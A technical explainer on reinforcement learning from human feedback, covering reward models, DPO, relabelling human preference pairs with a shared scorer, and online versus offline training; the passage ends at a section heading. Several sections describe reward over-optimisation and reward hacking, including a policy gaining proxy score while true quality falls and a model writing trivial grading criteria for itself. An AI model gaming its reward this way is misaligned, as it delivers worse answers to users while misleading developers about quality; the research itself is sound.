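# Using One Reward Model to Label Both Human Preference Data and a Policy's Own Outputs

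## Reward models, preference data and the shared scorer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which answers are better. Developers use it for qualities they cannot write down as a rule, such as helpfulness, tone or the merit of a short story. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic pipeline into three steps: train a language model that can follow questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model by sampling its answers and rating them with the reward model. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The language model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible answers for each prompt.

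A reward model can score any text, so many pipelines use the same one on two kinds of data. It scores new answers from the policy, which is its original use, and it also scores the human-labelled pairs that existed before training began. Both kinds of data then get their training signal from one model, so any error in its scores can enter training through both.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

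A preference pair is one prompt, two answers, and a label for the better answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the longer answer. The label records that choice but not the reason for it, which could have been the name, the caution or the length.

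Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used comparisons rather than numerical scores because they found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and that comparisons were almost as useful. Comparisons are noisy too, since the researchers themselves agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts, against 25% for random guessing.

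The usual bridge from such choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength r, and that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose, so it is about 0.31 if the person chose A and about 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. Pairs that the model orders wrongly change the parameters much more than pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin. For example, a difference of 3 in favor of the chosen answer gives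 a probability of 95% and a loss of 0.05, so that pair has little effect.

Lambert describes how developers take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and usually train for just one pass through the pairs to avoid overfitting. Liu and colleagues point out that when the score is a weighted sum of the language model's internal features, this training is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

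Only the difference between the two scores affects the predicted preference. If both scores in the example were 10 points higher, A would still win 73% of the time, so a raw score of 1.5 means nothing on its own. Ziegler and colleagues set the scale by convention, shifting and scaling the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the initial model's answers.

### From scores to a policy

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move is to train the policy to produce whatever scores highest. That goes wrong quickly, because the reward model is only reliable near the kind of text it has seen. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

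maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy and π₀ the reference policy. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference policy's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

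This objective has an exact optimum:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy's probabilities are the reference policy's probabilities, each multiplied by an exponential of the score and divided by Z(x) so that they sum to one. In the example, suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the reference policy produces A 20% of the time. The optimal policy then produces A about 40% of the time at β = 1, about 65% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1.

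The same exponential applies to the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates A relative to B by half a point, the odds in favour of A are too high by a factor of 1.6 at β = 1 and by a factor of 148 at β = 0.1. The penalty restrains the policy, but it does not depend on whether a score is accurate.

Computing this optimum directly is infeasible for a real language model because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used in much early RLHF, approximates the optimum by repeatedly sampling answers, scoring them and making small updates to the policy.

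Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes another route. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimum to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Read this way, every policy implies a reward function. An answer has a high implied reward if the policy has made it much likelier than the reference policy did. The awkward Z(x) term depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry compares two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains goes into the Bradley–Terry loss, with y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one:

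loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

DPO therefore trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the implied rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. With no optimisation error, DPO and the two-stage method arrive at the same policy. In practice, however, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that a falling DPO loss does not guarantee a rising expected reward.

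### Offline and on-policy data

DPO does not depend on which model wrote the answers. This is convenient because preference data is expensive and most public data contains other models' answers. An offline dataset consists of preference pairs that exist before training starts. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy data as pairs from the policy in training or a recent checkpoint of it.

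Offline pairs come with human labels, but on-policy pairs still need labels from either a person, which is slow and expensive, or a reward model. DPO removed the reward model from training, but the second option brings it back as a labeller. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the older approach, in which the same preference data either trains the policy directly or trains a reward model that then scores the policy's own answers. Pipelines with a shared reward model do both at once.

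### Once round the loop

Put together, the process runs like this:

1. Fit a reward model to human preference pairs.
2. Score both answers in each offline pair with that model, and use the result to replace or supplement the human label. This is relabelling.
3. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy.
4. Score those answers and turn the scores into new preference pairs. The labels on them are pseudo-labels: a model produced them, and training treats them as given.
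5. Train the policy on both sets of pairs.
6. Go back to step 3 with the updated policy.

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a widely usable recipe for steps 3 to 6. In each round, the algorithm samples answers at two levels of randomness, ranks them with one fixed reward model, and pairs the best with the worst. It then adds these pairs to those from earlier rounds and runs DPO on the full set. The paper's own run used 60,000 prompts over three rounds and started without an offline dataset. The algorithm can include one, and uses its existing labels unchanged.

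Step 2 has a separate literature. *Binary Reward Labeling* (2024) converts an offline preference dataset into one with a reward for every item. It requires a single reward model to generate all the rewards, so that the same item always gets the same reward.

After step 1, no person looks at an answer again unless someone arranges it. Otherwise, human judgement affects the rest of the loop only through what the reward model learned at the start.

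### Where the scorer comes from

Three arrangements go under the name of a shared reward model, and they carry different risks.

Developers sometimes use the scorer to relabel the same pairs they trained it on. Some of its agreement with the human labels may then be memorization. When it disagrees with a label, its score reflects the pattern across the other pairs, so relabelling might correct a labeller's slip or might overrule someone who noticed something unusual. Relabelling adds no new human information. Dong and colleagues liken training on such a scorer's labels to semi-supervised learning, and cite earlier work in which this approach still beat training on the offline pairs alone. The particular danger is that a developer mistakes a good fit to the training pairs for evidence that the labels are right.

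A scorer trained on other data avoids that circularity. Dong and colleagues trained theirs on a mixture of open preference datasets. When the scores from such a model conflict with an offline label, the conflict at least reflects other labellers' judgements. But those labellers may have had different instructions or tastes, so relabelling can unintentionally replace the standard that the offline dataset was meant to capture.

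In the third arrangement, the scorer is derived from the policy itself. DPO's implied reward is the clearest case, since any DPO-trained policy can rate answers by how much more likely training has made them. The scores therefore change whenever the policy does, and any misconception in the policy also affects them. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) studies a related setup, in which a model writes its own grading criteria, then writes an answer, and earns reward when the answer meets the criteria. The paper describes this reward as a measure of self-alignment and warns that the model could learn to write a few criteria that are trivial to satisfy. To counter this, it adds a second reward based on external criteria.

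### Self-consistency and accuracy

Using the same scorer for the offline pairs and the on-policy samples makes the labels consistent across both sets. This consistency is separate from accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which the scorer's choice matches the judgement it is supposed to reproduce.

A reward model can be consistent without being a good judge of quality. For example, a model that simply counts words always gives the same answer the same score, and if it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C. Its labels on old human-written pairs and on new samples from the policy are perfectly consistent with each other, but it might judge quality barely better than chance. Any fixed model that gives each answer a single score is consistent in this way by construction, so consistent labels are not evidence that the model judges quality well.

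A reward model's accuracy also depends on the pairs used to measure it, and the model that is more accurate on those pairs may not train a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict with reward models that give the verdict immediately. The reasoning models were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every size tested, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. But when each kind was used to train a policy on the policy's own stories, the models that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of model were also trained differently, so these results don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

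### The gold reward model method

Measuring a scorer's errors on a policy that changes during training would require many new human labels at every stage. Most of the evidence on shared scorers therefore comes from studies that replace the human labelers with a stronger reward model, called the gold model.

Later work follows the setup in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling (drawing N answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest), and scored the results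 with the gold model. Because the gold score defines true quality in this setup, the researchers could see exactly where over-optimisation began, with the proxy's score still rising as true quality fell.

Ziegler and colleagues tried an early version of this setup in 2019, using a classifier of positive and negative Amazon reviews in place of human labellers, and also checked it against people. Human labellers, asked to choose the more positive and happy continuation of a passage, preferred the output of a model trained on human feedback to that of the classifier-trained model in 77% of cases. That classifier was crude by present standards. The gold model of Raychev and colleagues is a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counts as the better one. On 1,000 held-out pairs, it agrees with the votes 79% of the time. The disagreement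 is present before any policy has begun to drift, and Reddit votes are themselves a loose measure of good writing.

A few further limits apply to the method generally:

- Gold models are steadier than people. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) lists the greater variability of human preferences among the differences between this set-up and the real world.
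- A policy can overfit the gold model too, if the gold model's labels drive the training for long enough. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) guards against this with GPT-4 as a second judge, and counts a policy as "hacked" if it improves under the gold model and gets worse under GPT-4.
- The method leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation.

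They also raise the possibility that reward models correlate substantially with one another. This matters a good deal for a shared scorer, because the experiment can't detect an error that comes from a blind spot the gold model and proxy share. Gao and colleagues built both the gold model and the proxies on GPT-3, and Raychev and colleagues built all of theirs on Qwen3. Gold-model results are still good evidence of how errors grow under optimisation, but they probably underestimate how large those errors would look to people. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) defends its 7-billion-parameter gold model by noting that it is far larger than the proxies. That is a reason to trust it over the proxies, but it is little evidence of how closely the model matches human judgement.

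### Where learned reward models are still in use

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. Reinforcement learning on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it has replaced reward models in many of their former uses. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes rewards from rules or verifiers as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible, because a policy can more easily find flaws in a learned reward. It also notes that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked.

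Lambert describes how published training recipes changed between 2022 and 2025. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, the whole final stage of training aimed to maximize a reward model's score. DeepSeek-R1, from 2025, was first trained at large scale on checkable reasoning problems, and reward models for general preferences were used only in the last stage. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives much the same account of DeepSeek-R1.

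NVIDIA's 2026 reports describe the mixture in more detail. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single RLVR stage that covers safety and chat as well as mathematics, code and tool use. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) runs RLVR and RLHF together, and sends each sample to a verifier or a reward model depending on its task. Even DPO no longer implies a learned judge, since *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) sorts answers to its visual tasks into good and bad by whether the outcome was correct.

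The boundary is not sharp. Some answers are objectively right or wrong but hard to check by rule, such as a long mathematical expression with many equivalent forms. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier mattered a great deal for these. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, in which a language model marks an answer against explicit criteria and the marks are added up to give a reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that this makes training depend strongly on the quality of the model doing the marking. Rubric marks are easier to read than a single score, but they are still a learned judge's opinion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric but the model from before training when they didn't, even when a stronger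 verifier had done the marking.

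## Scoring the human-labelled pairs again

Once a reward model has scored both answers in an offline pair, the developer has both the person's choice and the score gap d = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻), where y⁺ is the answer the person chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected. If d is negative, the reward model scored the rejected answer higher. The size of d also estimates how much better one answer is, which the person's label doesn't show.

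Developers can use d to overwrite the label, soften it to a probability, set a margin, tell the policy how good each answer is, or drop the pair. Several of these methods modify ordinary DPO, which minimises −log σ(m), where m is the policy's implied reward for y⁺ minus its implied reward for y⁻.

### Overwriting and softening labels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, 2024) tried overwriting on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs, each in a different random order, and averaged the ten score gaps for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs. A separate reward model trained only on the bottom fifth did worse than chance on validation pairs, and flipping the labels in that fifth made the pairs useful for training. A model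 trained on the next fifth learned almost nothing, with accuracy near 50%.

They also compared the human labels with GPT-4's on held-out pairs, in groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the pairs with the highest average gap, 54.4% of those with a gap near zero, and 16.4% of those with the lowest. So the gap predicts which labels another judge would dispute. But GPT-4 and the reward models may share some preferences that people don't, which could explain part of the drop in agreement.

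Softening is less drastic. It replaces the label with a probability q that y⁺ really is the better answer, and the reward model's loss becomes

loss = −q log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) − (1 − q) log σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)).

With q = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps falling as the gap grows. With q = 0.8 the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.39 and rises beyond that, so softening limits how far one doubtful label can move the scores.

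In Wang and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained with flipped or softened labels made PPO more stable, even without a KL penalty. GPT-4 Turbo judged the resulting policies clearly better on harmful prompts, but the improvement was smaller on ordinary requests for help.

The probability q can also change during training. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, start every label at q = 1 and, after each pass through the data, move it towards the reward model's current prediction:

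q ← (1 − γ) q + γ σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The motivating example has three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first option with the second, but only one of the first with the third. Under Bradley–Terry, the third option has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it does, ordinary training raises its learned reward above the first option's without limit, and a policy that maximises the learned reward picks the wrong option.

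With smoothing, a pair compared many times moves the rewards quickly, before its labels have changed much, so the reward gap settles near the value that matches the observed win rate. A pair compared once moves the rewards slowly, so its label drifts to about one half first and then has little influence. This works only if γ is in the right range relative to the learning rate. Where comparisons of the same two options go both ways, the equations' only equilibrium is indifference, so training has to stop before the real preferences are lost too.

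Zhu and colleagues tested the method on new labels for HH-RLHF, which they drew from a 6-billion-parameter reward model treated as the true reward. Ordinary reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two passes, while the smoothed ones kept improving. Policies trained against the ordinary models over-optimised within a few thousand steps, while those trained against the smoothed models kept gaining true reward. But the label noise in this test was random by construction, which is the kind of error smoothing is designed for, and they acknowledge that bias in human preference data may also contribute to over-optimisation.

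Dynamic labels apply a similar update to the policy itself, with no separate scorer. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, work out which label would make the training gradient zero and move the current label towards it. If s is the probability the policy currently gives to y⁺ winning, and p⁺ and p⁻ are the shares of comparisons that y⁺ won and lost, the target is

(s − p⁻) / (p⁺ − p⁻).

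For a pair that someone has compared only once, this is just s, so the label moves towards the policy's existing preference. Pairs with many comparisons still move the policy to the observed win rate, while pairs with few leave it near its starting point. This protects a good initial model from a few unlucky labels, but it also means that a correct label on a rare topic does little to change a model that started out wrong.

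The paper combines dynamic labels with a new preference loss called POWER. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, adding the labels raised the length-adjusted win rate by 2 to 4 points in each of four settings. The largest improvement over DPO was 13 points, of which 11 came from the new loss and 2 from the labels.

### Using the size of the gap

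DPO's loss has no finite minimum on a single labelled pair, because −log σ(m) falls for as long as m rises. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, show where this can lead. A policy can reach the optimum while giving almost no probability to the preferred answers, provided that it gives even less to the rejected ones. Their remedy is to train the policy's implied gap to equal the scorer's gap:

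loss = (d − m)².

A scorer gap of 1 now gives m a target of 1. The human label no longer affects the loss, since swapping y⁺ and y⁻ reverses the sign of both d and m.

Fisch and colleagues prove that minimising this loss gives the same policy as the standard reinforcement learning objective if the pairs cover every prompt and every possible answer. No real offline dataset comes close to that coverage. The proof also doesn't establish that the scorer is right.

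In the robustness test, an oracle reward model labelled pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Each training set contained 30,000 pairs, chosen so that the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. When the training pairs favoured shorter summaries, although the oracle generally favoured longer ones, every form of distillation beat DPO. The best results in those cases generally came from an ensemble of five reward models trained on subsets with different length preferences. An ensemble of checkpoints from one training run gave no benefit, presumably because they had all learned the same bias.

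Without an artificial bias, distillation's advantage over DPO nearly disappeared. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the policy distilled from a single reward model beat the starting model 65.6% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. When the two were compared directly, each won 48.2% of the time.

A margin keeps the human label and uses the scorer only for strength. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use

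loss = −log σ(m − Δ), with Δ = α log(d).

A pair with a large score gap d needs a larger m to reach the same loss. When d is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so near-ties need less separation than under DPO. When d is negative, meaning the scorer's ranking contradicts the human label, the logarithm is undefined, so a developer has to flip or drop those pairs first.

In a test on toxic prompts with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, the offset version cut toxicity by almost half, while DPO barely changed it. With 10,000 pairs, the gap began to narrow. These experiments treated a classifier as the true reward, so the offsets were correct by definition. A summarisation test that used human scores was less decisive. Across five sampling temperatures, the offset version beat DPO on 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of 100 prompts.

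Chittepu (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, proposes instead asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger. Their answers would add human information, which the gap between a reward model's scores can't do, but the reported tests took these judgements from existing scores or a language model.

### Conditioning on the score

All of these methods still teach the policy to avoid the rejected answer to some degree, even if it was nearly as good. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, put the score in the prompt instead. Suppose one answer scored 9 and the other 8. The pair becomes two training pairs, one with a target score of 9 in the prompt, where the first answer is preferred, and one with a target score of 8, where the second is preferred. An answer with score r(x, y) gets a reward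 of −(g − r(x, y))² under target score g, and ordinary DPO runs on the doubled dataset. At test time, the prompt specifies the top score, 10.

On UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, this raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 20.9% to 31.2%, compared with 21.5% for plain DPO. The win rate was still 29.6% when only half the prompts were used to keep the dataset no larger than the original. The effect on academic tests was smaller, and Mistral-7B's average was slightly lower than with plain DPO.

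One variation took its scores from DPO's implied reward after a first round of training on the same pairs. It reached 32.6%, slightly above the version with GPT-4's scores, but did worse on one of the other benchmarks. These scores added no new judgements to the data, so the gain must have come from using the existing labels differently. The result shows a benefit of rescoring, but is not evidence that the scores corrected anything.

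### Filtering, and scoring pairs the model has seen

Filtering avoids having to decide whether the reward model or the original label was right. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, rescored five open preference datasets with the reward model from *RLHF Workflow*. In four of the datasets, the model agreed with the given label on only 70–80% of pairs. Filtering on these scores or on ratings of prompt quality alone was not enough, but filtering on both produced a mixture that was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and did better on key benchmarks.

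A high agreement rate would not have shown that the labels were good, especially if the reward model had been trained on them and had memorised their mistakes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging reward models by their accuracy and calibration on held-out pairs.

Disagreement on a training pair is more informative, because the model's scores go against a label it was trained to reproduce. This makes it striking that Wang and colleagues found disagreement on a quarter of the pairs. But their ten models had all trained on every pair, so any wrong labels that all ten had memorised would look correct.

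Cross-fitting removes this problem. The procedure for 10,000 pairs is:

1. Divide the pairs into five parts of 2,000, keeping all pairs with the same prompt together.
2. Train a reward model on four of the parts and score the fifth with it.
3. Repeat until every part has scores from a model that never saw its labels.

It takes five training runs instead of one and produces five scorers. A different model may later score the policy's answers, so the score gaps may not be on the same scale.

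Holding out data for each model is an old idea in this field. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) set aside a fraction 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, to validate each reward predictor. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-fitting to select data. It splits the data in half, trains a DPO model on each half, and measures each model's loss on the other half. It repeats this for three different splits and averages the three out-of-sample losses for each pair. A method that included training on only the lowest-loss half of UltraFeedback raised AlpacaEval win rates by 9–16% over DPO.

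Gao, Li and colleagues flipped the labels on the 40% of pairs with the highest losses in a smaller, carefully curated dataset and found no improvement, though flipping should also have helped if most of these pairs were mislabelled. They concluded that many were correctly labelled but too hard for the model. In support of this, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. So even when the scorer disagrees with a label out of sample, the scorer can be wrong.

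Cross-fitting can't remove errors that the annotators share. If most of them favoured longer answers, each model will have learned to favour longer answers, whichever part of the data it was trained on.

### A worked example

Suppose the human labels on 10,000 pairs are right 75% of the time, the scorer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The scorer is right on 80% of the 2,500 mislabelled pairs (2,000) and wrong on 20% of the 7,500 correctly labelled pairs (1,500). Replacing the human labels with the scorer's therefore changes 3,500 labels, correcting 2,000 and spoiling 1,500, so the number of correct labels rises from 7,500 to 8,000.

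The scorer is therefore right on only 57% of the disputed pairs. A soft label of 57% reflects that accuracy, while overwriting the human label treats the scorer's choice as certain. Dropping the disputed pairs leaves 6,500 pairs, of which 6,000 are labelled correctly.

Independence is a generous assumption when the scorer learned from the same annotators, because it will have picked up some of their mistakes. Keep its accuracy at 80% on the correctly labelled pairs, and let it fall on the mislabelled ones:

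| Scorer's accuracy on mislabelled pairs | Labels corrected | Labels spoiled | Net change | Agreement with human labels | Correct among agreed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (independent errors) | 2,000 | 1,500 | +500 | 65% | 92% |
| 70% | 1,750 | 1,500 | +250 | 67.5% | 89% |
| 60% | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 | 70% | 86% |
| 50% | 1,250 | 1,500 | −250 | 72.5% | 83% |

Agreement with the human labels rises as the benefit of rescoring disappears, so a developer who watched only the agreement rate would think the scorer was improving. In the limiting case, a scorer that has memorised all 10,000 labels corrects none of them because it agrees with every one.

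The scorer's overall accuracy also falls down the table, from 80% to 72.5%, which removes the gain because overwriting every label replaces the annotators' accuracy with the scorer's. If the scorer repeated half of the human errors but was accurate enough on the other pairs to stay at 80% overall, overwriting would still gain 500 correct labels. Filtering would work less well, since about 16% of the pairs on which the scorer and annotators agreed would be wrong, compared with 8% under independence.

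### When people disagree

The example, like most of this literature, assumes that every pair has a right answer. Wang and colleagues state this assumption openly, describing human choices as a noisy view of underlying truths. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) flips a fixed share of labels at random to represent annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory", which treats differences of opinion as mistakes.

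Some labels are clearly mistakes. *RE-PO* (2025), a method that estimates how much to trust each label, gives an example in which the prompt asked for only a single number from 1 to 14. The preferred answer gave the right number but then rambled through a series of unrelated problems. The method gave that label a weight of 0.037.

Other pairs have no correct label to recover. In one HH-RLHF pair, a user wanted help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asked what kind of running they were interested in, and the other asked what kind of program they wanted. The average gap between the two answers' scores across ten reward models was 0.0027. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree. Measured agreement is low enough for this to matter. Wang and colleagues cite 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers,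 and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers.

Suppose 60% of people prefer a brief answer to some question and 40% a detailed one. With one annotator per pair, four labels in ten will favour the detailed answer, and a good scorer will mark all of them as suspect. Overwriting them turns a 60–40 split into unanimity. A soft label of 0.6 keeps the split but doesn't record who preferred which answer. If the 40% are mostly beginners who need the detail, the scorer would need information about who was asking, which the label doesn't include.

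This also affects how to interpret the evidence for relabelling. On the original validation labels, Wang and colleagues' ordinary reward model was more accurate than those trained on flipped or softened labels. They interpret this as overfitting to noise, and the ordinary model's unstable results on GPT-4's labels give some support to that. But if part of the "noise" was a consistent minority taste, the ordinary model had learned a real preference that the corrected data no longer contained. Researchers could tell which it was if several people judged the same pair, but not from a single label per pair.

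Newer methods also allow for pairs that carry no usable preference in either direction. *PLC-DPO* (2026) separates these from pairs whose label should be reversed, and notes that earlier corrections mostly treat a label as either right or backwards.

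## What the scorer's labels on new answers can teach the policy

In the other half of the loop, the scorer labels the policy's new answers. One objection is that if the scorer learned what people prefer from the offline pairs, its labels can only repeat what those pairs already contained. If a developer collects 93,000 human comparisons and then has the scorer label a million new pairs, those labels add no human comparisons.

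The exact form of the objection is the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. If Y carries some information about X, and someone computes Z from Y alone, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Let X be what people prefer, Y the offline dataset, and Z the scorer's labels on the policy's answers. Then the labels reveal no more about people's preferences than the offline dataset did. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, conclude that fitting a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling from the policy can't create any.

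The inequality holds only if the labels depend only on the offline pairs, but they often depend on more. A scorer usually starts as a pretrained language model. It may learn from the pairs that people like accurate answers, and use facts from pretraining to score answers on subjects no annotator saw. That helps the policy if the scorer has information the policy lacks, which is more likely when the scorer is a larger or different model. A scorer trained on other preference data can also pass on the judgements in that data.

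The inequality also limits only the amount of information, not how hard it is to use. Swamy and colleagues compare this to a Sudoku puzzle. The printed clues already determine the solution, so filling in more squares adds no information, but it makes the puzzle easier to solve. The scorer's labels could similarly help the policy make better use of existing human judgements, but they can't correct a preference that the scorer learned wrongly.

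### When the reward model makes no difference

Swamy and colleagues first prove that under ideal conditions the labels don't help at all. They compare offline training, which fits the policy directly to the preference pairs, with online training, which fits a reward model to the same pairs and then optimises the policy against it. Their first theorem makes two main assumptions:

- The reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions. A policy counts as expressing the reward log π(y | x), the log-probability it gives to an answer.
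- Both stages of training find the exact optimum, which is unique.

The theorem also replaces the usual reference policy with a bonus for keeping the policy's answers varied. In the proof, offline and online training both begin by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss on the same pairs over the same set of functions, so they find the same function. The learned reward r(x, y) therefore equals log π(y | x), where π is the policy that offline training finds. Online training then optimises a policy under r and the bonus. The best such policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)), which is π(y | x), so the second stage returns the policy that offline training already found.

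If there are only two possible answers, A and B, and people prefer A 73% of the time, the reward model learns a gap of 1 between them. The best policy for that gap produces A 73% of the time, and offline training reaches the same 73% directly.

A second theorem covers DPO with a reference policy. It also assumes that the policy class contains the best possible policy for the data. Neither theorem depends on how many pairs there are or how well they cover the possible answers.

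Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show that online training and DPO still tie when neither model can express the true reward, as long as both models can express the same things. The methods can differ when one model is more capable than the other. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the ideal policy, online training does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If the limitation is in the reward model instead, DPO does at least as well as online training. They also prove that an online version of DPO can beat both methods when both models are limited. That version uses people's true preferences on the new answers, so the result shows the value of collecting more human judgements, which a shared scorer doesn't do.

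### Online training still wins

Swamy and colleagues then tested the prediction on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. To keep the two methods as similar as they could, they started the policy and the reward model from the same fine-tuned model and trained both on the same human preference pairs.

Offline training ran DPO on the human pairs. Online training sampled 25 summaries of each post from the starting model, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the top and bottom ones. Both used the same optimiser, optimiser settings and number of training steps. Each experiment was repeated with three random seeds, and GPT-4o compared the results on 600 posts.

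Online training clearly beat offline DPO. The gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the share of the preference data given to both methods varied. A round of online training also improved the policy that offline DPO had produced, even though the reward model was trained only on pairs that DPO had also used. The online policies did better on the mathematical objective too, so GPT-4o's preferences as a judge can't explain the whole result.

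The theorem must therefore fail somewhere in practice. Swamy and colleagues consider several explanations that other researchers had proposed.

One explanation is that offline training doesn't keep the policy close enough to the reference policy on answers missing from the dataset. They accept that this contributes to the gap, but adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO didn't close all of it in earlier studies, and their own two methods used the same form of regularisation.

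Another explanation, the Sudoku one, is that redundant labels make the optimisation easier. In a test of this, the policy summarised additional posts and the reward model labelled the results, which nearly tripled the training set but barely changed the win rate. This is good evidence against the claim that more reward model labels always help, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from the first batch.

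Reward models might also be better than policies at learning from a varied mixture of answers. Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset from the starting model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. A round of online training still improved the offline policy, but online training from the starting model now only matched offline DPO. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from the other models' summaries in the human pairs. The experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because it also replaced people's choices with those of GPT-4o, which judged the final results too.

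The remaining explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. The evidence supported this, since ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies used as reward models did, and were better at picking the best of many samples. But this doesn't explain why two models with the same starting point and the same data should differ.

### Is judging easier to learn than generating?

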